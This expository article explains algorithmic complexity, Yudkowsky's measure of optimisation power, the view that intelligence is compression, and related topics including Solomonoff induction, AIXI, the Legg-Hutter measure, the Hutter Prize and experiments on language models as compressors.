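# Intelligence, algorithmic complexity and optimisation power

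## What algorithmic complexity and optimisation power measure

Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It is now the central quantity of algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object (a text, a number, an image) regardless of how probable the object was. Optimisation power is a newer and less settled idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in 2008 as a measure of how small a target a mind hits among all possible outcomes. It also applies to mindless processes such as natural selection. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both are measured in bits.

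People who argue about what intelligence is use both algorithmic complexity and optimisation power. Some hold that intelligence is the ability to find short descriptions, others that a more intelligent system must itself need a longer description, and some conclude that no system cut off from the world can make itself smarter. Their opponents reply that optimisation power, the ability to bring about rare, preferred outcomes, has little to do with description length. A fair amount of this disagreement arises because "complexity" in ordinary English suggests having many parts, and because people don't specify whether they mean the complexity of the program, its data, or whatever the program has built so far.

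### The shortest program

The number 2^1000 takes 1,001 binary digits to write out, yet six characters were enough to name it here. Li and Vitányi (2008), in *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, set it beside other numbers of a thousand bits for which it is hard to see any description much shorter than the number itself. To make the contrast exact, one has to fix what counts as a description. The theory's choice is a program, itself a string of zeros and ones, for a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a suitable interpreter. The algorithmic complexity of a string x is then the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

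K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) use K to measure physical entropy. Like most authors, they require that no valid program be the beginning of another. This lets the machine tell where a program ends, so two programs can be placed end to end without a separator.

The value of K(x) depends on the machine U used in the definition, but switching to another machine V changes it by at most a constant that depends on the two machines and not on x. A program for V can run on U if an interpreter for V is put in front of it, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most the length of that interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately pessimistic case in which the interpreters compress to 12 gibibytes (about 10^11 bits), far larger than any practical one they know of, and find that even this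 is negligible on the scale of physical entropy.

The constant is a problem for short strings because one can always design a machine that prints a chosen string in response to a one-bit program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that there is an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101. That seems too strong for ten-bit strings, since the choice of machine can reverse the order. The problem mostly disappears for strings of a million bits, provided the machine wasn't designed to give a particular string a short program.

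A second, more serious limitation is that no program computes K. Suppose a program a million bits long did. We could then add a short loop that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first whose complexity is at least a billion. The loop and the number "one billion" take few bits to write, so the whole program is not much longer than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem is closely related. It says that for any given formal system there is some threshold L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, although nearly all strings do. Finzi and colleagues note that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

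K(x) can be approximated from above. Ebtekar and Hutter describe running every program that is at most slightly longer than x for a fixed time, and keeping the shortest one that prints x. With more time, the length of the shortest program found eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can tell in general when that has happened, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print x. Every practical figure for the complexity of a long string is therefore an upper bound, equal to the length of the shortest description anyone has found.

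Two strings of a million bits show how far the bound can be from the truth. The first comes from fair coin flips. Finzi and colleagues point out that there are 2^n strings of length n but at most 2^(n−c) programs of length n − c or less, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that saves c bits. The chance that a million coin flips have a program of 999,980 bits or fewer is thus below one in a million. A program that contains the string and prints it needs a million bits for the string, about 40 more to mark its length, and a constant. The complexity of the coin flips is therefore almost certainly a million bits, to within a few dozen bits plus that constant.

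A short program can print the first million binary digits of pi. It needs an algorithm for calculating pi, which takes a few thousand bits at most in an ordinary programming language, and the number one million, which sets where it stops and takes about 29 bits. The digits look as patternless as the coin flips, and the usual statistical tests do not distinguish the two. An ordinary file compressor would leave both at about a million bits, which is close to the algorithmic complexity of the coin flips but several hundred times that of the digits of pi.

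### What computation can add

Let f be any computable transformation: sorting a list, running a simulation, training a neural network. How much more complex than x can f(x) be? Take the shortest program for f and the shortest program for x, put them end to end, and place in front a fixed instruction to run the two and apply what the first yields to what the second yields. The result is a program for f(x), perhaps a wasteful one, and the shortest program can only be as long or shorter. Hence the non-growth rule:

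K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is the length of the fixed instruction. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, remark that K(x) + K(f) is the tightest upper bound that holds in general, so no cleverer argument would improve on it across the board.

The rule allows complexity to grow, as long as the growth comes from f. If f is a table containing a million coin flips, f(x) may well be a million bits more complex than x. The rule also allows complexity to fall, since a transformation that erases everything turns the most complex string into the simplest. Falls are limited only when f is reversible. Ebtekar and Hutter show that K(f(x)) and K(x) then differ by at most K(f), up to a constant. If x and f also have no information in common, complexity cannot drop by more than that constant.

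The application that has caused the most argument is to a closed system, by which is meant here a deterministic computation that receives no input and no random bits after it starts. Call its program p, including whatever data it starts with, and its state after t steps s_t. Anyone who has p and the number t can reproduce s_t by running p for t steps. So the state costs at most the program, plus the number t, plus a constant. A whole number t costs at most about log t + 2 log log t bits (logarithms to base 2), the second term being the price of marking where the number ends:

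K(s_t) ≤ |p| + log t + 2 log log t + c

For t = 10^30, log t is 99.7 and 2 log log t is 13.3, so the sum is 113 bits. A computation of 10^30 steps may have filled a huge amount of memory with intricate structure, but by this measure its state is more complex than its starting program by at most 113 bits plus a constant. Ebtekar and Hutter make a similar calculation for the universe. Its age is less than 2^203 Planck times (the Planck time is a natural unit, far shorter than anything a clock can resolve), so specifying any duration up to now takes at most about 219 bits.

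The logarithmic term is small but real. If a program only counts, its state after t steps is the number t in binary. Most values of t have no description much shorter than their binary form, so describing the state takes about log t bits. The counter will eventually display a string as complex as the million coin flips, but only after something like 2^1,000,000 steps. Janzing and colleagues note that, more generally, when a simple system starts in a simple state, describing its state after time t essentially amounts to describing t.

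Physical systems around us gain complexity much faster than this, which Ebtekar and Hutter attribute to randomness. A deterministic law short enough to write down cannot raise K by a physically meaningful amount. In their account, a coarse-grained description of the world, which rounds off positions and momenta, behaves as if it had a supply of coin flips, and those flips account for the growth. Another approach is to change the measure. K ignores running time, so a program that takes a trillion years is as good a description as one of the same length that takes a second. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) points out that if only programs that finish within a set time are allowed, a state that takes very long to recompute may count as complex.

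### Program, data, state, and part of a state

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky states the rule without the logarithm, saying that a closed system can never increase in algorithmic complexity. Whether this is exactly right depends on which of at least four things one is describing.

The algorithmic complexity of a closed system can refer to the program alone (such as the rules of a simulation), the program with its data, or the state at a given moment. The first two can differ greatly. A learning algorithm may take only a few thousand bits, but if it starts with a terabyte of text in memory, that terabyte counts towards the system's complexity from the first step. Describing the state at a given moment takes the program, its data and a few more bits to specify the moment. Yudkowsky's unqualified statement is true of the program with its data, and of the system's entire history,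 which they generate. For the state at a given moment, it is off by the logarithm of the number of steps.

The fourth candidate is a part of the state. This is the least intuitive case, because a part can be far more complex than the whole. A very short program can print every string of a million bits, but printing only one of them, chosen by coin flips, takes a program of about a million bits. Yudkowsky applies this to the universe. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, then a program of about that length computes the whole universe. The Earth by itself has a much higher complexity, since a program for the Earth must also specify where in the universe to look. He thinks locating the Earth might take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms, though this estimate depends on his view that all the branches of quantum mechanics exist.

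How one picks the part therefore matters. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, stops after a preset number of generations, and prints the organism with the highest score. The winner may have an intricate biology, but its algorithmic complexity is no greater than the program's, up to a constant, because the program is a complete description of it. If someone made a few million random changes to the simulated biology, the complexity of the system would rise sharply, because any exact description would have to list the changes. Changes that followed a compact principle would add only the length of that principle.

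### Optimisation power

Nothing so far has depended on whether an outcome is good for anything. The tournament's winner and a string of zeros can have similar complexity, and a scrambled organism has more than either. Yudkowsky's other quantity starts from this side. In *Optimization* (September 2008) he gives the recipe, and he refines it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008). It needs two inputs besides the outcome. One is an objective, a ranking by which outcomes count as better or worse. The other is a baseline measure, a weighting of the possible outcomes that describes how likely each would be if nothing were steering. Collect all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually came about, add up their weight, and divide by the total. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

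optimisation power = −log ( weight of outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ total weight )

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes of equal weight, ranked without ties. A system that brings about the best outcome has hit a share of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits. The second best gives 2/1,024, or 9 bits, the 512th gives 1 bit, and the worst gives 0. Each further bit halves the target. In Yudkowsky's example, 20 bits correspond to a target of one in a million.

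A blind draw from the 1,024 outcomes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits and averages about 1.4, so one high score is weak evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* added that if any optimiser present were known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, however unlikely it was by chance. The measure gives the probability of doing at least this well without an optimiser, but the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have done.

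The same outcome can score differently under a different objective. If the ranking of the 1,024 outcomes is reversed, the system that scored 10 bits scores 0, and if all outcomes are equally good, every outcome scores 0. A bigger problem is that an objective chosen to rank the actual outcome first gives any outcome 10 bits. Yudkowsky gives the example of thirty coin flips that produce an ordinary-looking jumble, which is worth 30 bits relative to a mind that wanted exactly that jumble. The economist Robin Hanson objected under the September post that, without some narrow prior on possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky's answer, which borrows from the theory of description length, is that attributing an objective to a system is legitimate when stating the objective and the system's power shortens the total description of what one goes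 on to observe. An objective invented afterwards to fit the thirty flips is as long as the flips, so it saves nothing. This answer works well for systems that can be observed repeatedly but is less helpful for a single event.

The baseline measure makes as much difference. If the ranking of the 1,024 outcomes stays the same but the best one carries half of the total weight, perhaps because it tends to happen anyway, bringing it about scores only 1 bit. If the weights stay equal but another 1,024 outcomes are added, all worse than the old ones, the same achievement goes from 10 bits to 11, even though the system did nothing different. Yudkowsky's example of a Toyota Corolla shows the same dependence on the baseline. Among all the ways to arrange its roughly 10^29 atoms, the car is an astronomically small target. Among only the running vehicles one could build from the same atoms, it still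 works better than most, but it scores fewer bits because the total no longer includes arrangements that are not vehicles. He also observes that people tend to use a baseline in which the solutions obvious to a human already have most of the weight, so a machine that finds them seems to have done nothing. With the chess computer Deep Blue, one can count the bits in every game it wins, or credit its programmers once and treat the wins as expected.

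A figure for optimisation power is a measurement only if its objective and baseline are stated. Algorithmic complexity, K, also depends on the choice of universal machine, but each such machine can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. There is no such limit on how much changing the baseline can change optimisation power.

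Critics in the comments also complained that the number reflects the size of the problem space and ignores the resources the search uses. The best of N blind draws lands, on average, near the top 1/N of the outcomes, so a thousand tries yield about 10 bits and a million about 20, with no intelligence involved. Exhaustive search always finds the best outcome, so no method can score higher. Yudkowsky's remedy was to keep optimisation power as a measure of the result and to reserve the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains, with efficiency measured as power divided by the resources used. He did not say how to weigh time against memory or materials, and he conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure outside small formal domains. In 2023 mattmacdermott, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, was still reviewing rival proposals and asking whether optimisation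 could have a universal scale in bits, like the one Claude Shannon gave information.

### Three things "intelligence is complexity" can mean

Given these two quantities, the slogan that intelligence is complexity, or is essentially related to it, divides into three claims. Evidence for any one of them may not bear on the others.

It can mean that intelligence is skill at finding short descriptions. K then measures the data outside the system. Given a million digits of pi, a skilled system finds the few thousand bits that generate them and can use those to predict the next digit, while an unskilled one stores every digit. The claim does not specify how complex the system itself is, and the procedure above that approaches K(x) is a very short program. No system can have this skill perfectly, because K is uncomputable. Solomonoff induction, the ideal of prediction built on the same idea, is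 also uncomputable.

Another reading, that intelligence is the amount of complexity a system contains, is false if taken literally. A disk full of coin flips has about the highest complexity its size permits, and Yudkowsky points out that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would raise one's complexity as well. A system can also be highly capable with little complexity. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which plays games at a superhuman level but learned from no human games, only from the rules and a training algorithm, both simple to describe. Its network is large, so the obvious description of it is long, but by the non-growth rule its algorithmic complexity is small if no true randomness entered the training.

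Someone defending complexity as a measure could switch to a kind that excludes randomness. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, report that later work can formally separate "structural", or meaningful, information from random information. One such measure, sophistication, is roughly the complexity of the simplest set of which the string is a typical member. For coin flips that set is just "all strings of this length", so their sophistication is close to zero, as it should be. But Chaitin's theorem applies here too, and nobody can prove that a specific string has sophistication above a modest constant. AlphaZero is also still a problem, because sophistication, like K, puts no limit on computing time, so the short program that trains the network still counts as a description of it.

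The remaining reading is that complexity is necessary for intelligence, so any system that can do certain things must have at least a certain K. This is much weaker than equating the two, since a complex system may still be able to do nothing, but it is the claim that theorems support. One theorem, which Yudkowsky discusses, says that a program that correctly decides whether each program up to a given size ever halts must itself be about that size or larger. Those who argue against self-improving machines combine a minimum of this kind with the non-growth rule. Yudkowsky objects to the step from "a system that can solve all problems of complexity N must have complexity of about N" to "a system that gains complexity can solve more problems", which he calls a non sequitur. Added complexity may meet a requirement for solving more problems without providing the ability to solve them. The minimum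 could still matter to a closed system that had already reached it. Whether any real system is near it depends on how high the theorems place it and for which tasks.

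## The view that intelligence is the ability to compress

People who hold that intelligence is skill at finding short descriptions usually start from prediction. To act well, an agent has to anticipate what will happen, which it can only do by finding regularities in past data. Those regularities also allow a shorter description of the data. Since 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has sponsored a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* states the rationale in its strongest form, that compression ratios can count as measures of intelligence. The link between prediction and compression is a theorem, but connecting them to intelligence needs further assumptions, and most of the objections concern those.

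### Why a predictor is also a compressor

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. The best code length for a symbol with probability p is −log p bits (logarithms to base 2, as before). A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014.

A simple predictor, applied to the string 01010101, gives 0 and 1 even odds for the first symbol. After that, it counts how often a symbol has differed from the one before it. If *a* of the *b* transitions so far were changes, it gives another change the probability (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 2).

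| Symbol | Its predicted probability | Cost in bits | Product of the probabilities so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.585 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 4/5 | 0.322 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 0.263 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 6/7 | 0.222 | 1/14 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.193 | 1/16 |

The symbols take 4 bits in total, half the length of the string. If the pattern had broken at the last symbol, that symbol would have had probability 1/8 and taken 3 bits, for a total of 6.8. If the pattern had held for a million symbols, the whole string would have taken about 21 bits.

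A single symbol can't be sent in 0.193 of a bit, but arithmetic coding avoids this problem by coding the whole string as one number. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities, keeps the piece that belongs to the actual first symbol, and divides that piece again for the second. After eight symbols the remaining piece is 1/16 wide, and five binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. The receiver runs the same predictor, identifies the first symbol from the piece that contains the number, updates the predictor, and repeats the process for the next symbol. Rounding adds less than two bits to the entire file, however long it is.

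A compressor can also be used to predict the next bit, by comparing how long its output is when a 0 follows the text so far with how long it is when a 1 does. If the version with 0 is three bits shorter, that amounts to odds of eight to one on 0. So improving prediction, as scored by −log p, improves compression by the same number of bits, and vice versa.

One cost is missing from the table. The receiver needs the predictor as well as the coded number, so a full description of x contains both, and this gives an upper bound on algorithmic complexity:

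K(x) ≤ K(P) − log P(x) + c

where P is the predictor and P(x) the probability it gave the whole string. In *Data Compression Explained*, a textbook by the compression researcher Matt Mahoney, the decimal digits of pi take 4 bits each in a fixed code and 3.4 in a slightly cleverer one. No method that treats the digits as patternless can do better than log 10, which is 3.32. A predictor that contains an algorithm for pi gives each correct digit a probability close to one and pays almost nothing per digit, at the price of a K(P) of a few thousand bits. The equivalence holds for both predictors. It gives no help in finding the second one.

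### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's way around having to find the right predictor was to use all of them. Feed a universal machine U with coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), so the chance that the output begins with x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

One can predict the next symbol after x by comparing M(x0) with M(x1). Each program that has reproduced the data so far adds weight to the symbol it outputs next, and shorter programs add more weight.

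*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a question from intelligence tests to show why this view seems right. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both 2k, which continues with 10, and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which continues with 58. The test marks 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people already treat a preference for simple hypotheses (Occam's razor) as part of intelligence. If the program for the polynomial is 30 bits longer than the program for 2k, Solomonoff's mixture gives the polynomial about a billionth of the weight it gives 2k.

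The theoretical case for the mixture rests on a guarantee. One way to make U print x is to give it a program for some computable predictor P, followed by the arithmetic code for x under P. M counts this program along with all the others, so M(x) can't be smaller than P(x) by more than a factor of about 2^K(P). In bits:

−log M(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P) + c

Over a sequence of any length, then, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of a computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, plus a constant. If the best predictor for some source takes 1,000 bits to write, the excess averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. Nobody has to know in advance which predictor is best, or even what sort of source it is. But M, like K, is uncomputable, and the number of programs an approximation has to try doubles with each extra bit of program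 length.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, to an agent that also acts. Its hypotheses are programs, weighted by 2^(−length) as before, that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI discards the programs that disagree with its history, computes the expected total reward of every possible plan under the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan. A plan can make later actions depend on what the agent learns along the way.

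For example, suppose AIXI has one decision left and only two programs still fit its experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their normalised weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. Going right gives 0.3 if the shorter program is right and 1 if the longer one is. The expected rewards are 0.40 for left and 0.44 for right, so AIXI goes right, although left would be better if the simplest explanation of its experience were correct.

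Legg and Hutter turned the ideas behind AIXI into a score for any agent whatever. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had to decide how an agent that may not understand language is to find out what the goal is. Their solution is the one used on animals. The environment sends a reward signal, and the agent has to discover what earns it. They considered discounting later rewards but rejected it, because any fixed discount rate sets a horizon (about 20 steps if each step's reward counts 5% less than the last) and some tasks need a longer one. Instead they consider only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The score of an agent π is then

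Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

The K in this formula is the complexity of the environment, and the formula doesn't include the agent's length. Legg and Hutter define an agent as any rule for choosing actions given the history so far, and they explicitly allow uncomputable rules and a human pushing buttons. So a trillion-bit lookup table and a page of code that always chooses the same actions get the same score. Legg proved a theorem about how complex a powerful computable predictor must be, but the theorem limits which programs can score well and isn't part of the score.

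Because of the weights, an environment that takes 10 bits to specify can contribute at most 1/1,024 to the total, and one that takes 100 bits at most about 10^−30. An agent can therefore gain almost nothing from skill in one complicated setting unless the skill carries over to simpler ones. This fits Legg and Hutter's remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while the computer Deep Blue would be useless without human help. The weighting is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence shows in the handling of complicated situations, since those barely affect the total.

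Legg and Hutter's formula scores agents by the reward they collect and doesn't include compression. Compression only explains how an agent could collect reward across so many unfamiliar environments. AIXI, which comes top in the ordering of agents from which Legg and Hutter derived their measure, learns by Solomonoff induction. The claim that intelligence *is* compression goes further than this, because AIXI also needs a reward and a way of planning.

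### The Hutter Prize

Hutter and Mahoney used text for a test that doesn't need infinite computing power. In his *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney argues that ideal compression of text would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. If a predictor gives every possible reply exactly the probability that a human would make it, a machine can draw its replies from that distribution, and the judge cannot tell the machine from a person. Anything people know that affects what they write also affects these probabilities, so a compressor that lacks the knowledge needs more bits to encode the text. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives an example from speech recognition, where a good model of English must rank "recognize speech" far above the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach".

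The prize is now for compressing enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. Entrants submit a compressed file and the program that unpacks it, and the size of both counts, so storing data in the program gives no advantage. The program has to run on an ordinary processor in about 50 hours, with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. An entry that beats the record by at least 1% wins the percentage improvement times €500,000. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, as it stood in April 2026, the record belongs to fx2-cmix, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted in September 2024. Its total is 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per character, which improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned them €7,950. The 2019 starting point was 116,673,681 bytes, so the total fell by about 5% in five years.

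Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file without the hardware limits, and a high ranking on it doesn't win a prize. In March 2026 its leader was nncp, a compressor built around a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), at 107.3 million bytes. Tom's Hardware's later article *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* lists cmix-neif 2.0 at 89.35 megabytes, about a fifth below the prize record. It also reports that all twelve entries above tufazip, the program in its headline, combine a Transformer with hand-built models.

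Tufazip itself uses no hand-built models and shows how a large neural network can be used under the rule that everything counts. Its Transformer has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up three times as much space as the whole submission. Tufazip stores only the compressed text, the program and a 4.33-megabyte starter network, and rebuilds the large network while unpacking. The unpacking program predicts a piece of text, decodes it, trains on it and goes on to the next, repeating exactly the same predictions and training as during compression. By the non-growth rule, the finished network adds almost nothing to the complexity of the files that produce it. Rebuilding it takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors.

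It is unclear how much intelligence these file sizes measure. Mahoney cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English carries about one bit per character, and several programs now compress enwik9 below that, though none of them could hold a conversation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because much of enwik9 is repetitive markup, and Mahoney's argument concerns ideal compression, where the last few per cent may require most of the understanding. But this also means that a 1% gain can come from many things other than understanding. The Hutter Prize rules allow programs that work only on this file. The main changes listed for *fx2-cmix* include a transformation made for Wikipedia pages and a new order for the articles. In *cmix-obias*, a later submission, code that runs 76% faster leaves time for a larger neural component. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent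 entries fit enwik9 too closely, and asks whether the programs are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues instead that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI because it counts the size of the model towards the score. Adding a terabyte to a model to save a hundredth of a bit per byte reduces the total size only if there are more than 800 terabytes of text to compress. The essay proposes allowing models of any size and testing them on future edits to Wikipedia, which they can't have memorised. This seems a better test of capability, but it gives up the connection with K, because the score would no longer be the length of a complete description.

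### Language models as compressors

In the best-known experiments on compression with language models, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding to turn Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, into a general compressor. As they report in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Chinchilla shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. It is surprising that a text model beat formats designed for images and sound. But these percentages don't include the size of the model, which is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor, so under its rules Chinchilla would lose to PNG by an enormous margin.

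*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) tested the claim about intelligence more directly. It took about thirty publicly available language models, measured how many bits per character each needed for text outside its training data, and compared this with the model's average score on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95, meaning that models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view. However, the models were built in much the same way, so their size and the quality of their training data could be driving both numbers. A correlation within that group can't show that compression alone would produce the skills, and it is weak evidence about very different systems, such as fx2-cmix, which compresses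 English very well but can't answer a question.

Later compressors need much smaller models. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a small language model with several simpler predictors and reaches 0.94 bits per byte on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9. FineZip, an earlier system, reached 1.02 with a model 60 times as large. These figures again exclude the size of the model. The language model may well have seen Wikipedia in training, so Tacconelli also tested a document published after the training data ended, and got 0.72. Memorisation can't explain that result, but one document is a small sample, and it may have been easy to compress.

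### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Some researchers have gone further and proposed that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei, for example, argue that training a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) approximates Solomonoff's weighting. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that such training only pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data. The training objective does not refer to programs or their lengths. They say good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff induction, because a program that only looks for repeated phrases also compresses well. They want tests in which the statistical patterns stay the same while the underlying programs differ. Mahoney's *Generic Compression Benchmark*, whose test data is the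 output of a million randomly generated programs, goes part of the way.

The exact Solomonoff mixture cannot be computed, so Zenil and colleagues built a small, computable one. It contains 177,591 rules that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit forever, some repeat a block of two to five digits, and the rest derive each digit from the one or two before it. Each rule has a description length in bits: 3.58 for "always 1", 6.17 for "repeat 01", and 20.43 for a rule that uses the last two digits. Each rule's weight is 2^(−length), so the simplest rules each count about 117,000 times as much as the most complicated ones.

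For comparison they used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, or KT, which predicts each digit only from how often it has appeared so far and has no preference for simple rules. If KT is added to the mixture with a tenth of the total weight, then by the same reasoning as in Solomonoff's guarantee, the mixture never needs more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than KT on any sequence. Their own version of such a mixture needed at most 3.316 bits more than KT. A predictor that worked like this mixture would have to stay within the same limit.

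They then tested 26 language-model checkpoints from five families, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and versions of the same model at different numerical precisions count separately. They showed each checkpoint the start of a digit sequence, took its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 as the next token, and rescaled these to add up to one. None stayed within 3.32 bits of KT. On each checkpoint's worst 24-digit sequence, the best checkpoint needed 4.5 bits more than KT, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

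This is weaker evidence against Solomonoff induction than it sounds, because the limit of 3.32 bits follows from the choice to give KT a tenth of the weight. Solomonoff's mixture gives it roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for KT. If that program takes 150 bits on the chosen machine, true Solomonoff induction could fall up to 150 bits behind KT, which is further than any of the 26 fell. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model's gap could have a larger limit. It matters more whether the gap stops growing, as it must for any mixture that includes KT. They followed six checkpoints up to 256 digits. The gap levelled off at between about 7 and 13 bits for the three checkpoints where it was smallest, and was still growing for the other three when the test ended.

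The three models that levelled off also gave the most probability to tokens other than the three digits, and the rescaling discards that probability (up to 83% of the total for one of the 26). Zenil and colleagues also could not establish that larger models come closer to favouring short rules. Larger models seemed to do so in one family, but the trend was reversed in another, and part of the pattern disappeared when a space followed each digit. They therefore limit their conclusion to language models read as digit predictors in this format.

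In a smaller experiment they separated compression from finding the rule. Each predictor saw the first 16 bits of a sequence produced by one of 48 hidden rules and had to continue it for 64 bits. Context-tree weighting, a standard statistical compressor, had a much lower loss when predicting the next bit than a small Transformer trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 bits against 6.89), but both got 54% of the continuation right. Methods that searched through explicit rules got between 64% and 75%. Giving equal weight to all the rules that fitted the data did best on average, ahead of weighting them by program length, which got 65%. So having the right kind of hypotheses helped a great deal, but preferring short ones, the distinctive part of Solomonoff's proposal, didn't help on this set of rules.

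None of this contradicts Huang and colleagues' finding that language models which compress text better also tend to do better on benchmarks. That correlation holds whether or not the models weight programs by length. If the 26 checkpoints don't work like Solomonoff induction, their abilities come from a more limited kind of compression, and the theorems about M don't automatically apply to them.

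### A compressor has no goals

Predicting exactly what will follow from every action gives no reason to prefer one action to another. In the AIXI example, if the reward for going right under the longer program drops from 1 to 0.7, the expected reward of going right falls to 0.38 and AIXI goes left, even though the two programs and their weights are unchanged. Legg and Hutter accept this, which is why they added the reward signal.

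Defenders of the compression view can argue that a reward takes few bits to specify, and that the general skill lies in learning how the world works, which helps with any goal. They can also point out that people's writing and behaviour reflect their goals, so a good enough predictor of people will produce goal-directed behaviour when its predictions are used as actions. Mahoney's argument about the Turing test relies on this, and language models answer questions this way.

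Compression seems a fair account of learning but a poor one of planning, unless computation is unlimited. In chess, for example, the rules fit into a short program, and anyone who has it can work out the position that results from any sequence of moves, so nothing about the game itself is left to compress. Choosing a good move is still hard because there are far too many continuations to check. AIXI avoids this problem because its definition allows unlimited computation, but real players can't. A predictor trained on the games of strong players could choose good moves by imitation, but someone or something had to find those moves first.

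### The choice of universal machine

The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on prediction. A strange machine may give the right hypothesis a very low weight, but rival hypotheses lose weight whenever they predict wrongly, and the total extra loss is at most a constant number of bits. Hutter and his student Jan Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this guarantee fails for agents that act.

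Their construction starts, roughly, with any policy that earns some reward, such as sitting still in a place that gives a little reward each step. It then uses a universal machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves like the real one as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. AIXI running on this machine gives that world so much weight that deviating never looks worthwhile, so it follows the policy for ever. Its belief is false, but it could only discover this by deviating, so no amount of data collected while following the policy corrects it.

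The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness because its weights also depend on a machine. Switching machines changes each K(μ) by at most a constant, but a 100-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 2^100, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Bennett (2024) notes in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that AIXI is therefore optimal only if it uses the same universal machine as the measure that scores it. He concludes that claims about AIXI's performance are subjective and that simplicity is a property of how a hypothesis is written, and he proposes a criterion other than description length.

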